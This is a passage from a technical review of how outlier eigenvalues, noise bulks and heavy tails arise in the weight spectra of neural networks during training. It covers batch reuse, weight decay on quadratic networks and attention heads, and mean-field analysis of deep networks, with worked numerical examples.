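| Target | Fresh batches find | A reused batch finds |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | z₁, then z₂ | z₁ and z₂ |
| z₁ + H₃(z₂) | z₁ | z₁ and z₂ |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | z₁ | z₁ |
| A | z₊, then z₋ | z₊ and z₋ |
| B | z₊ | z₊ |

In the third row, reuse fails because the label stays the same if z₂ and z₃ both change sign.

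Gradient descent can overcome the symmetry of an even target when the number of steps grows with d. Lee and colleagues prove that a variant of gradient descent that reuses batches learns any single-index target from about d^max(k*−1, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where k* is the generative exponent. For polynomials, k* is at most 2, so about d examples are enough whatever the degree. This disproves a conjecture that gradient descent on the squared loss needs at least about d^(k/2) examples even when it reuses batches.

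The following counts are for d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Examples | H₃ | H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d^degree | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| One step on a fresh batch | d^k | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| One new example per step | d^(k−1) | 1 million | 1 billion |
| The same, with a smoothed loss | d^(k/2) | 32,000 | 1 million |
| Reused batches | d^max(k*−1, 1) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

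The proof behind the last row assumes that the layers are trained separately and that each neuron has its own polynomial activation, but ordinary networks behave similarly. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on H₃. It reached a low test error with roughly d examples when it took repeated steps on one batch, but with fresh examples it had not begun to find the direction after about d². The repetitions needn't be consecutive, since *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds a similar effect in standard training over several epochs. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) finds that if the generative exponent is 1, multi-pass training with a suitable activation can start to learn the direction from any fixed multiple of d examples.

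For even targets, reusing the batch also helps because it approximates power iteration, a standard way to compute a top eigenvector. Near a random start, the update is roughly the average of y·xxᵀ over the batch, multiplied by the neuron's weight vector, so each step on the same batch multiplies by the same matrix. If that matrix has an outlier eigenvalue, the corresponding eigenvector overlaps with the target direction. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) uses this observation to prove that the test error vanishes with order d examples and order d² time. It recommends stopping the first layer's training at an intermediate time. Stopping too early leaves noisy directions in the weights, while training too long would probably let the top eigenvector dominate weaker but still relevant directions.

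Whether the outlier exists depends on n/d, as in any BBP transition. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* derives the critical ratio for networks with a fixed number of neurons. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the gradient is large, then follows directions in which the loss curves downwards. The critical n/d is the ratio at which the spectrum of the Hessian at the start of the second stage has a phase transition. The two stages also give a quantitative explanation of grokking, in which the test error improves long after the training error has fallen.

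However, relabelling can't explain every advantage of reuse. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) points out that relabelling doesn't remove the log d factor when the generative exponent is 2, yet full-batch descent still needs fewer examples in the case the paper studies.

### Outliers that appear during training

Over a long run, an outlier can emerge because the spike grows or because the bulk shrinks. Park and colleagues analyse a linear network that learns a rank-one matrix, where both happen. In the simplest version, with isotropic inputs and unlimited data, the weights at time t are

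W(t) = e^(−t)·W₀ + (1 − e^(−t))·s·uvᵀ

If W₀ is a square Gaussian matrix with its bulk edge at 2, the edge at time t is at 2e^(−t) and the threshold for the spike is e^(−t). An outlier therefore appears at t = ln(1 + 1/s). A target matrix of strength s = 0.5 would produce no outlier if added to the initial weights, but during training it produces one at t = 1.1.

In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for nonlinear classifiers, but they follow the curvature of the loss instead of the weights. Along the training path, they use test data to compute the Hessian and the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. In the first task, a one-layer network has to separate k Gaussian clusters. The outlier eigenvalues corresponding to the cluster means are present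 from the start, and within order d steps the weights lie almost entirely in the span of the outlier eigenvectors.

The paper's second task is the XOR problem, with four clusters in two classes, and a two-layer ReLU network. The part of each matrix for the output weights starts with only one outlier, which arises because ReLU outputs are never negative. As the first layer turns towards the cluster means, the hidden features of those means grow, and eventually four outliers leave the bulk, one for each cluster. The paper calls this a dynamical version of the BBP transition and illustrates it with d = 1,000, 20 neurons and noise variance 0.1 around means of length 1.

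Training on this task sometimes ends at a poor classifier that recognises only some of the clusters. The weights still align with the outlier eigenvectors in these runs, but there are fewer outliers, only as many as the clusters the network can distinguish. Alignment between weights and curvature therefore doesn't show that training has succeeded, but the number of outliers could, if one knows how many to expect. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using this number to decide when to stop training. Their proofs assume well-separated Gaussian clusters and fresh examples at each step.

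### Spikes unrelated to the target

In these classification tasks, the outliers reflect real structure in the data. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, find that training also creates spikes in directions that carry no information about the target. They split each neuron's weight vector into a part along the target direction β and a remainder perpendicular to it,

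wᵢ = mᵢβ + wᵢ⊥

and follow the N × N matrix of inner products between the remainders. Their inputs are isotropic, so nothing in the data favours one perpendicular direction over another.

In the main example, a ReLU network with d = N = 1,000 learns a tanh target from 2,000 fresh examples, one per step, with both layers training together. Before training, the eigenvalues of this matrix form a Marchenko–Pastur bulk that ends at 4. After training, the largest eigenvalue is 63.3 ± 1.6 (standard deviation over five runs). Divided by N, this eigenvalue accounts for only about 5.5% of the average squared length of the remainders, but it equals 40 ± 3% of the average of mᵢ², which measures what the network has learned about β.

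The spike comes from a pattern that all updates share. If g is the part of the current input perpendicular to β, one step changes the remainder of neuron i by

−(η/N) · (error) · aᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · g

Both g and the error are the same for every neuron. The slope σ′ of a ReLU neuron is 1 about half the time, so the average pattern across neurons is close to a/2, where a is the vector of output weights. Each step therefore adds a new random direction g with nearly the same pattern across neurons. The updates sum to a rank-one matrix, a times an error-weighted sum of inputs, plus smaller terms that spread over the bulk.

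One can check the size of the eigenvalue with a rough estimate. If the output weights have variance 1 and the error keeps its initial variance of 0.39, then with η = 0.8 the squared strength of the rank-one part after 2,000 steps is about 125. Since the error falls during training, a value of 63 is reasonable. The estimate also implies that the eigenvalue is proportional to d when N and the number of examples grow with d. Demir and Doğan found that halving the dimension multiplied the eigenvalue by 0.52 ± 0.02, so a larger network would not make the spike disappear.

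This is closely related to the noise in Xᵀy that limits the overlap after one step, since that noise is also a label-weighted sum of irrelevant input components. The projection makes the useless part visible as a separate spike, but in the full weight matrix the useful and useless parts may well form a single outlier, because Demir and Doğan also find that the mᵢ quickly become nearly proportional to the output weights. From the numbers above, the useful part would have a squared strength of about 158 and the useless part about 63, which gives an overlap with β of roughly 0.7.

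The useless part matters because it correlates the neurons' errors. A new input's random projection onto the spike direction shifts the responses of many neurons together. Independent shifts would largely average out over 1,000 neurons, but a shared shift reaches the output. Demir and Doğan approximate the remainders by a bulk plus spikes and show that the test error then splits into three parts: the error of the average prediction, the variance from the bulk, and the variance from the spikes. The variance from the spikes is positive unless the spike pattern happens to cancel in the output layer. If the output weights again have variance 1, I estimate this variance at roughly 4% of the label variance in the example above, which is a modest effect.

 

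To test whether training the remainders helps, Demir and Doğan froze the remainders' directions and trained only their lengths, the mᵢ and the output weights. They used d = N = 300 and 6,000 examples. Random features had the highest test error, followed by one large step, ordinary training, and training with frozen directions. The mᵢ grew at a similar rate in the last two, so faster learning of β doesn't explain the frozen network's lower error. However, freezing the directions also stopped the remainders from growing in length, which reduces the variance as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes.

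They then simplified the frozen network by fixing the lengths and forcing the mᵢ to be proportional to the output weights. This cut the number of trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301 and barely changed the test error. These variants are not practical training methods because they all require knowing β in advance. The theorems also assume a smooth, bounded activation and fresh examples, while the main simulations use ReLU. With reused examples, the remainders contain information about the training labels. Hidden progress depends on that information, so freezing the remainders could do harm.

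An outlier in trained weights is therefore not necessarily a useful feature, even if it is far outside the bulk, appears in every run and grows with the size of the network. Whether it is useful also depends on the task, since a direction that is useless for one target may carry the signal for another.

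## Calculating the weight spectrum at the end of training

The weights become harder to calculate with each training step. If training runs until it converges, one can instead calculate the minimum of the training loss directly. Exact formulas exist for wide two-layer networks with a quadratic activation and weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The trained weights again behave like a spiked matrix, with a noise bulk, outliers and a BBP transition, except that weight decay can remove most or all of the bulk.

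### From a quadratic network to a low-rank matrix

The network computes

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ [(wᵢ·x)² − |wᵢ|²] / d

where subtracting |wᵢ|² gives the output mean zero on isotropic inputs. Since (wᵢ·x)² equals xᵀ(wᵢwᵢᵀ)x, the output depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix:

f(x) = (xᵀSx − tr S) / √d, with S = WᵀW / √(Nd)

The output is linear in S. Apart from a constant factor, the eigenvalues of S are the squared singular values of W, so they can't be negative. If N ≥ d, there is no other restriction on S.

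Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is the trace of WᵀW, or √(Nd) times the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Because S has no negative eigenvalues, this sum is its nuclear norm, the standard penalty in low-rank matrix estimation. Training the network therefore amounts to estimating S from n linear measurements with a nuclear-norm penalty.

To see what this penalty does, suppose that the data suggest the value x for one eigenvalue. Minimising ½(s − x)² + τs over s ≥ 0 gives

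s = max(x − τ, 0)

With τ = 1, the values 5, 1.2 and 0.8 become 4, 0.2 and 0. A squared penalty, ½τs², would halve all three and remove none, because its slope vanishes as s approaches zero, while the slope of the nuclear norm penalty stays at τ. Ridge regression with a quadratic kernel fits the same linear function of S but penalises the squared entries of S, so it does not favour low rank.

### The spectrum at the minimum

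Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, solve this problem for N ≥ d. The labels come from a target matrix S* of the same kind, plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ, and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors. Because S has about d²/2 free entries, n grows in proportion to d² here, not d. They prove that the eigenvalues of the learned S follow the same distribution as those of

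S* + δZ − τI, with negative eigenvalues replaced by zero

where Z is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The network thus ends up with a noisy copy of the target matrix, cut off at a threshold. The noise level δ and the threshold τ solve two equations, one of which is equivalent to

2(n/d²) · δ² = E + Δ/2

Here E is the sum of the squared entries of S − S*, divided by d. It equals half the average squared error on new inputs. The noise in the matrix therefore comes from the label noise and any part of the target the network has not learned.

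The matrix S* + δZ is a spiked model. An eigenvalue s of the target produces an outlier only if s > δ. The outlier is at s + δ²/s, and its eigenvector has an overlap of 1 − δ²/s² with the corresponding eigenvector of the target. Weight decay then subtracts τ.

For example, let d = 400 and δ = 2, and let the target's i-th eigenvalue be 20/i. Suppose λ puts the threshold at the edge of the bulk, so τ = 4.

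| Target eigenvalue | With noise | Learned eigenvalue | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 2 or less | inside the bulk | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 400 eigenvalues remain nonzero. Summing the errors gives E ≈ 0.37, compared with 1.64 for a network that has learned nothing. With Δ = 0.5, the noise equation then gives n ≈ 12,400, about 15% of the number of free entries in S.

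The learned S does not depend on the width N, provided the penalty is rescaled to match, so a network with 100d neurons learns the same S as one with d. An earlier theorem shows that every local minimum is global when N ≥ d, so if gradient descent converges to a minimum, it must reach this spectrum. In simulations by Erba and colleagues at d = 300, the test error of gradient descent closely matched the formula.

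### Power-law targets

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a target with a power-law spectrum, whose i-th eigenvalue is √d · i^(−γ) for some γ > 1/2. The example above has γ = 1. The paper finds eight phases, depending on the number of examples and the weight decay. In the table, small weight decay means λ below 1/√d and large means λ well above d^(γ−1/2). The labels contain noise, and the errors leave out constants.

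| Weight decay | Number of examples | Spectrum of S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | below d | nearly all zero | constant |
| small | d to d·d^(4γ/(14γ−5)) | small bulk and outliers | (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)) |
| small | from there to d² | bulk and outliers | rises as (n/d²)^(2/5) |
| small | about d² | large bulk | peak of order λ^(−2/3) |
| small | d² to d^(2γ+1) | bulk, with outliers merging at its edge | d²/n |
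| small | above d^(2γ+1) | heavy tail | d²/n |
| large | below λd^(3/2) | all zero | constant |
| large | λd^(3/2) to λd^(γ+3/2) | outliers only | (λd^(3/2)/n)^(2−1/γ) |
| large | above λd^(γ+3/2) | heavy tail, shifted down | (λd²/n)² |

The row at n ≈ d² is the boundary between two phases, where the double descent peak appears. With large weight decay, the last row applies until n reaches about λ²d². Beyond that, weight decay no longer matters and the error falls as d²/n.

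A heavy tail appears once even the weakest target eigenvalues stand out from the noise and exceed the threshold. The density of large eigenvalues then falls as x^(−1−1/γ), as it does in the target. With d = 400, Δ = 0.5 and little weight decay, the heavy tail appears at about eight million examples.

Defilippis and colleagues split the error into three parts, each of which corresponds to a part of the spectrum.

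- Underfitting comes from target eigenvalues that the noise hides or the threshold removes. In the example it contributes 0.10 to E.
- Overfitting comes from the part of the noise bulk that lies above the threshold. It is zero in the example, because τ is at the edge of the bulk.
- Approximation error comes from the outliers, whose sizes and directions are slightly wrong. It contributes the remaining 0.27.

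Without the threshold, and with δ still at 2, the positive half of the bulk alone would add 2.0 to E, more than the whole target contributes when the network learns nothing. The error can therefore rise with more data when weight decay is small. As n approaches d², new outliers keep emerging, but the network also fits more label noise, and the bulk's contribution to the error grows faster than the error from underfitting shrinks. The number of outliers therefore predicts the test error poorly unless one also measures the bulk.

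The best λ in this range is of order √n/d, up to logarithms. This value puts the threshold near the edge of the bulk and removes the peak. The spectrum then consists of zeros and outliers, and the error falls at the same rate as the best possible estimator's.

### Working out one exponent

The exponent in the phase where the error first falls follows from the spiked model. Once E is small compared with Δ/2, the noise equation gives δ² ≈ Δd²/(4n). The number K of learned eigenvalues is the index at which the target's eigenvalue drops to δ. Setting √d · K^(−γ) equal to δ gives

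K ≈ (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2γ))

Underfitting is the sum of i^(−2γ) over all i above K, which is of order K^(1−2γ). The K outliers each add an error of order δ²/d = K^(−2γ), so together they contribute the same order. In terms of the data, the total is

error ∝ (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ))

If the target's eigenvalues decay as 1/i, then γ = 1 and the error falls as (n/d)^(−1/2). Halving the error then takes four times as much data, because the network has to learn twice as many eigenvalues and each new one is smaller than the last. For γ = 0.75, halving the error takes eight times as much data, and for γ = 2 it takes about 2.5 times as much.

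With small weight decay, this phase is short. For γ = 1 and d = 1,000, it ends at n/d of about 22, so the error halves only about twice before overfitting dominates. With the best λ, the error keeps falling at the same rate until n/d is of order d², here a million.

The theorem of Erba and colleagues doesn't cover this calculation, because it applies only when n/d² and λ stay fixed as d grows. Its proof uses approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose error in this limit follows a few scalar equations called state evolution. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that these equations stay accurate when n grows at other rates and λ varies with d. The rates, the phases and the error split all depend on this conjecture. It is plausible, since simulations with d from 100 to 800 agree well with the predictions and mathematicians have proved a similar extension for ridge regression.

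Defilippis and colleagues study a linear network in which each input coordinate passes through two weights, a and w. Outside the phase where overfitting makes the error rise, they get the same exponents, up to logarithms and with n in place of n/d. Because a² + w² is at least 2|aw|, weight decay penalises the absolute value of the product, which gives the LASSO, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero. The agreement suggests that these exponents depend more on the thresholding than on the details of the network. The rise from overfitting does depend on the network. In the linear one, the error grows as 1/log(d/n) instead of as a power with exponent 2/5.

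### How gradient descent reaches this spectrum

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies how training reaches the minimum and what happens in a network with fewer than d neurons, neither of which a formula for the minimum describes. It analyzes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and lets N be any fixed fraction or multiple of d.

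Late in training, their equations reduce to gradient flow on a noisy copy of the target matrix. For a single direction, let x be the eigenvalue of the noisy matrix and z the eigenvalue that the network has learned so far. The reduced equation is then

dz/dt = 4r · z · (x − q − z)

where r sets the speed and q = λ/r plays the role of the threshold. If x is above q, z grows and settles at x − q. If x is below q, z decays to zero. So the dynamics produces the same thresholding as the nuclear norm, and in this equation larger eigenvalues grow faster.

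A network with N < d neurons keeps at most the N largest of these eigenvalues. It therefore has the full spectrum once N reaches the number of eigenvalues above the threshold, and adding more neurons does not change the spectrum. For N ≥ d, the final equations agree with those of Erba and colleagues.

Extra neurons can also add a misleading peak to the spectrum. In one simulation, Martin and colleagues gave the network 0.35d neurons and the target a rank of 0.3d. With plenty of data, the learned spectrum contained the target's eigenvalues and a separate narrow peak, which came from the few surplus neurons that had fitted noise.

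Most of this analysis is not rigorous. Martin and colleagues derive their equations with a method from physics, replace the matrices xxᵀ by Gaussian ones, and assume that the weights' early history eventually stops affecting them. They prove only their results about the reduced flow. Their simulations, mostly at d = 100, agree very well with the predictions. But the reduction is less well supported for networks below the minimum width, where their stability analysis finds a few unstable directions.

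### A single attention head

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, compares every token in a sequence with every other. The comparison is quadratic in the inputs before the final nonlinearity, so the same method applies. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) studies one head whose query and key matrices both equal W. The score for tokens a and b is x_aᵀSx_b/√d, with the mean subtracted when a = b. A softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

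Weight decay on W again becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on S. For n proportional to d², the learned S again has the spectrum of a noisy target cut off at a threshold, but the softmax also rescales all eigenvalues. With few examples, S collapses to a low rank, and outliers emerge as the amount of data grows. If the target has a power-law spectrum, the outliers can accumulate into a heavy tail, and the part of the error that data can remove falls with the same exponents as in the quadratic network.

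Boncoraglio and colleagues also train S itself, with a squared penalty, instead of W. This model can represent more functions, but for a low-rank target its test error is higher at every sample size they show. When the target's rank r is much smaller than d, training W needs on the order of rd examples, while training S needs on the order of d². The advantage of training W comes from the penalty, as in the comparison with a quadratic kernel.

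The main formulas are claims with only a proof sketch, and the power-law results use state evolution beyond the range where it has been proven. Simulations with Adam agree with both the formulas and the power-law results, but they use sequences of only two tokens, each an independent Gaussian vector. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) does a similar calculation for several heads, with n proportional to d.

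### Other explanations of heavy tails

In the quadratic network, the heavy tail is a copy of the target's spectrum. Other explanations for heavy tails don't require a power law in the target. An early one was gradient noise, the randomness from training on small batches. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) showed how this noise can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution, but left heavy-tailed spectra as an open problem.

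Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, remove gradient noise by using the full batch at every step. Their target has a single direction, so it cannot be the source of a power law in the weight spectrum. They train the first layer of a tanh network with 1,500 neurons, d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, using either gradient descent or Adam. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so in the first step every weight moves by about η.

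This explains why Adam produces a spike at a much smaller η than gradient descent. The first gradient is nearly rank-one, so its sign matrix is too, and the step adds a spike of strength up to about η√(Nd). The initial weights have variance 1, for which the BBP threshold is (Nd)^(1/4), so an outlier should appear once η exceeds roughly 0.03. In the experiments, an Adam step of η = 1 gave a clear spike, while gradient descent needed η = 2,000. Adam steps with η below 0.01 didn't improve the test error.

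When training continues with large steps, the spike and the bulk gradually merge into a heavy tail. This takes about 10 steps with η = 1 and up to 10,000 with η = 0.1. Kothapalli and colleagues prove only the step size at which Adam's first step produces a spike. They found experimentally that the spike and the bulk merge, and that networks with a fitted tail exponent between 2 and 2.5 generalise well.

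*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports a related case in which the target has five directions and the spectrum of the trained weights has five outliers and a heavy-tailed bulk. The theory of the penalised minimum accounts for the outliers but not the heavy tail.

A later paper, *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), reports that the number of steps the merging takes grows as a power of d and shrinks as a power of the first gap between spike and bulk. It also reports that a run that first develops a tail at step 5 can end with nearly the same exponent as one that does so at step 190. In *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset*, Liu (2026) proves a law of this form for a simplified model of Adam. However, the theorem assumes that the eigenvalues near the edge already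 follow a power law after the first spike, so it explains a tail's spread better than its origin. Liu also proves that Adam's update rule alone can't force a heavy tail, since the result depends on the gradients it receives.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, look for the cause in the structure of the feature matrix. The eigenvalues of an ordinary random matrix repel one another, which keeps the bulk compact. In a matrix whose eigenvectors can't point in arbitrary directions, the repulsion is weaker. Their model describes this with a parameter κ, which is 0 for a diagonal matrix and equal to the matrix size if there is no structure. For an aspect ratio g between 0 and 1, the density of large feature eigenvalues falls as

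x^(−1 − κ(1−g)/(2g))

With g = 0.5, this is x^(−3) for κ = 4 and x^(−2) for κ = 2, so a smaller κ, which means more structure, gives a heavier tail. The theorems assume a form for the distribution of trained features, which Hodgkinson and colleagues motivate with an idealised model of training. The model matches spectra from a small image network, but κ was fitted to each spectrum, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if κ had been predicted in advance.

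The accounts differ most clearly for targets with few directions.

| Account | Source of the tail | Target with one direction | What should change the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defilippis and colleagues | the target's eigenvalues | one outlier and no tail | the target |
| Kothapalli and colleagues | many large optimiser steps | a tail after enough steps | optimiser, step size, training time |
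| Hodgkinson and colleagues | structure in the features | a tail if the features are structured enough | the architecture |

Hodgkinson and colleagues object that if the data alone caused the tail, different architectures trained on the same data would have the same exponent, but measurements on real networks show that the exponents differ. This is a strong argument against data covariance as the only cause. It applies less directly to the quadratic network, whose inputs are isotropic. Nobody knows what the matrix S* would be for one layer of a deep network.

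The experiments of Kothapalli and colleagues don't contradict the theorem about the minimum either, because they apply no weight decay to the first layer and use a different activation. Training a quadratic network could test the two accounts directly. For N ≥ d and λ > 0, every minimum has the same limiting spectrum, so if Adam creates a heavy tail early in training on a target with few directions, the tail should disappear as training converges. A tail that remained after the loss reached its minimum would mean that the theory of the minimum is wrong or that the network is too small for it to apply.

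## Extending the calculation to deep networks

In a deep network, each layer's features are the next layer's inputs, so a spike affects the output only after passing through every later layer. Wang and colleagues calculate how these layers change the spike when all the weights are random. The calculation is harder for a trained network, because its spikes depend on the random weights they are added to.

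### What random layers do to a spike

Suppose the activation has mean 0, variance 1 and no quadratic part, like a rescaled tanh. Wang and colleagues follow the n × n conjugate kernel from layer to layer, with n and all the widths growing together. Each layer changes an outlier eigenvalue λ in two steps.

The activation first moves it to

ℓ = μ₁²λ + 1 − μ₁²

because the nonlinear part acts as noise of variance 1 − μ₁². This pulls every eigenvalue towards 1. For tanh, μ₁² is 0.93 after rescaling, so the outlier loses 7% of its excess over 1.

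The finite number of neurons then adds sampling noise. One neuron's outputs on the n examples form a random vector with n entries, and a layer of N neurons supplies N samples of it. This is the spiked covariance model again, with neurons as samples and examples as dimensions, except that the bulk is already spread out. Let γ = n/N, let t run over the previous layer's bulk after the activation step, and let

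A₁ = average of t/(ℓ − t), A₂ = average of t²/(ℓ − t)²

If γA₂ < 1, the outlier survives and moves to ℓ(1 + γA₁), and its eigenvector's overlap with the original direction is multiplied by (1 − γA₂)/(1 + γA₁). If γA₂ ≥ 1, the outlier merges into the bulk, and no later random layer recovers it. For a bulk concentrated at t = 1, the survival condition becomes the familiar ℓ − 1 > √γ.

In one example, Wang and colleagues use 5,000 inputs from a Gaussian mixture, an arctan activation, and 15,000 dimensions in the input and in both hidden layers. The inputs are noise plus three rank-one class patterns, with singular values 2, 1.18 and 1. The formulas give these eigenvalues, with the overlaps in brackets:

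| Pattern strength | Input data | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.42 (0.90) | 5.68 (0.80) | 5.96 (0.70) |
| 1.18 | 2.97 (0.67) | 3.59 (0.32) | in the bulk |
| 1 | 2.67 (0.50) | in the bulk | in the bulk |
| Edge of the bulk | 2.49 | 3.49 | 4.36 |

The largest outlier eigenvalue grows with depth, but its eigenvector becomes less aligned with the signal. The edge of the bulk rises faster than the outlier, so comparing raw eigenvalues between layers would wrongly suggest that alignment improves with depth.

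Wider layers preserve the signal for longer. The rule is simplest for a linear activation, with n/d and n/N both equal to γ. A pattern of strength s then survives L layers if

s⁴ > γ(L + 1 + Ls²)

With γ = 1/3, a pattern of strength 2 lasts nine layers, and with γ = 1/6 it lasts 18. The depth a pattern can reach therefore grows roughly in proportion to the width. Wang and colleagues see the same trend in tanh networks with widths from 2,048 to 10,240.

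Random layers can't improve the features for any particular task. Each one multiplies the overlap between an outlier's eigenvector and a fixed label vector by a factor below 1, so the overlap shrinks with depth from its value in the input data. Training can reverse this decline. In a tanh network that Wang and colleagues trained on two-class data, the overlap between the leading eigenvector and the labels increased with depth after 50 gradient steps. They have no formula for that experiment, but they have one for a simpler case.

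### A learned spike in the hidden features

The simpler case is the two-layer network of Ba and colleagues after a fixed number of gradient steps of constant size on the first layer. Together, these steps add nearly the same rank-one matrix to the first-layer weights as a single step of their combined size. Wang and colleagues calculate this network's conjugate kernel on n new examples.

The learned spike has to pass two thresholds to appear in the features. It first has to produce an outlier in the weights, which requires s > (N/d)^(1/4). The two steps above then apply to that outlier, with γ = N/n because the neurons are now the dimensions and the new examples are the samples. A spike can therefore produce an outlier in the weights but not in the features if there are too few new examples.

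For noiseless labels of variance 1, one can write the squared cosine between the outlier's eigenvector and the labels as a product:

b² · (overlap of the weight spike with β) · (1 − (1 − μ₁²)/ℓ) · (1 − γA₂)

where b is the coefficient of the target's linear part. One of the simulations has n = 2,000, d = 1,600 and N = 2,400, a total step size of 2, and a rescaled erf as both activation and target. If the labels are noiseless, the bulk of the kernel ends at 6.5 and the outlier is at 8.4. The four factors are 0.91, 0.44, 0.99 and 0.90, which gives 0.36. Most of the loss comes from the second factor, so the network mainly needs a better estimate of β from its training batch.

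This settles the main part of the conjecture of Ba and colleagues, though for a narrower class of targets. They conjectured that, for an odd activation and any Lipschitz target, the trained features and their Gaussian equivalent have the same singular values and the same overlap between the top singular vector and the labels. Wang and colleagues prove the predicted position of the outlier and its overlap with the labels for single-index targets that are smooth and have no quadratic part. This excludes targets with several directions and ReLU targets, which are not smooth and have a quadratic part. In other ways the theorem is more general than the conjecture. It allows several steps, and the activation need not be odd as long as it has no quadratic part. The formula also fits their simulations with a SoftPlus target, which has a quadratic part, so the restriction on targets may be an artefact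 of the proof.

### Why the classical formulas fail in a trained deep network

All of these results treat the spike as independent of the noise around it. In a deep network, this stops being true after the first few steps. A hidden layer with weights W receives features φ from the layer below, and its gradient on one example is proportional to gφᵀ, where g is the error signal from above. Backpropagation also sends Wᵀg to the layer below, and that layer's weights change accordingly. At the next step, φ contains a multiple of Wᵀg, so the spike that training adds to W depends on W.

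A small example shows how much this can matter. Let M₀ be a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose bulk runs from −2 to 2, and add a spike of strength s along the direction of r + aM₀r, where r is a random vector independent of M₀. If a = 0, the spike is independent of the noise, and the threshold for an outlier above the bulk is 1. Averaging over the bulk gives the threshold for other values of a:

s > (1 + a²) / (1 + 2a + 2a²)

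For a = 1 the threshold is 0.4, because the spike favours directions in which the noise is already large and positive. For a = −1 the threshold is 2. An analysis that ignored the dependence could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

The problem is milder in the one-layer linear network of Park and colleagues, where the initial weights only shrink during training, so a simple formula still gives the time at which the outlier appears. For example, with N/d = 0.5, a target of strength 1 and a step size of 0.1, the outlier appears at the sixth step if the initial weights have variance 1/d, and at the tenth if they have variance 4/d. For nonlinear and multilayer networks, they derive thresholds only for the first step and the first layer, and rely on simulations for later steps and other layers.

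### The simplest case of the new method

In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) handle the dependence with dynamical mean-field theory. This method from physics replaces a large number of interacting neurons with one representative neuron, driven by random noise and by its own past. They use it first to describe training and then to find the eigenvalues of the trained weights. The eigenvalue calculation is easiest to follow for an independent spike, where the answer is already known.

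Let M = M₀ + s·vvᵀ, with M₀ as above and v a unit vector independent of it. Take a probe vector h that changes according to

dh/dτ = −Mh

The component of h along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes as e^(−λτ), so h changes over time through a combination of contributions from all the eigenvalues. A Laplace transform in τ separates these contributions and turns the time derivative into multiplication by −λ, apart from a term for the initial value.

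Now let R be the response of one coordinate of h to a small push on that same coordinate. A push on one coordinate spreads to all the others through the entries of M₀ and returns through the same entries, since M₀ is symmetric. Summed over the many weak paths, this feedback is again R, which gives

R = 1/(−λ − R), so R = (−λ + √(λ² − 4))/2

The square root is real only for λ outside the interval from −2 to 2, so the response R gives the bulk of the spectrum. A single spike doesn't change R, because R is an average over all coordinates.

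To find the outlier, project h onto the spike. If C is the transformed inner product v·h, the equation for h becomes

(−λ − R + s) · C = v·h(0)

C blows up when the bracket is zero, which is where M has an isolated eigenvalue. Substituting R gives

s = (λ + √(λ² − 4))/2, so λ = s + 1/s

The right-hand side of the first equation is at least 1 for every λ above the bulk, so there is an outlier only if s > 1. A spike of strength s = 2 produces an outlier at λ = 2.5.

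If v depends on M₀, the projection has extra terms, and one has to track both the inner product of the probe with v and the response that links them. Lauditi and colleagues test this on a vector v(t) that evolves according to dv/dt = −Mv while M gains a small multiple of v(t)v(t)ᵀ at each moment. After 200 simulated steps, the outliers of M matched the predicted values.

### The determinant condition and the BBP time

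For a network layer, the trained weights are

W = W₀ + (1/√N₀) · [g₁φ₁ᵀ + g₂φ₂ᵀ + … + g_Sφ_Sᵀ]

where N₀ is the number of inputs to the layer. Each term is one update. Updates on single examples give S = batch size × number of steps. The method assumes that entry i of each φ depends on W₀ only through entry i of the vectors W₀ᵀg, and entry i of each g only through entry i of the vectors W₀φ. Wide networks satisfy this in the limit.

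The calculation requires four S × S matrices. Two contain correlations, which are the averages of φ(t)φ(t′) and g(t)g(t′) over the neurons for each pair of updates t and t′. The other two contain responses, which measure how much φ(t) changes when the noise it received through W₀ᵀ at update t′ changes slightly, and likewise for g. The mean-field equations for training give all four matrices.

Lauditi and colleagues arrange these into a 4S × 4S matrix A(z), which also depends on the initial bulk. The outliers are the values of z outside the bulk at which

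det A(z) = 0

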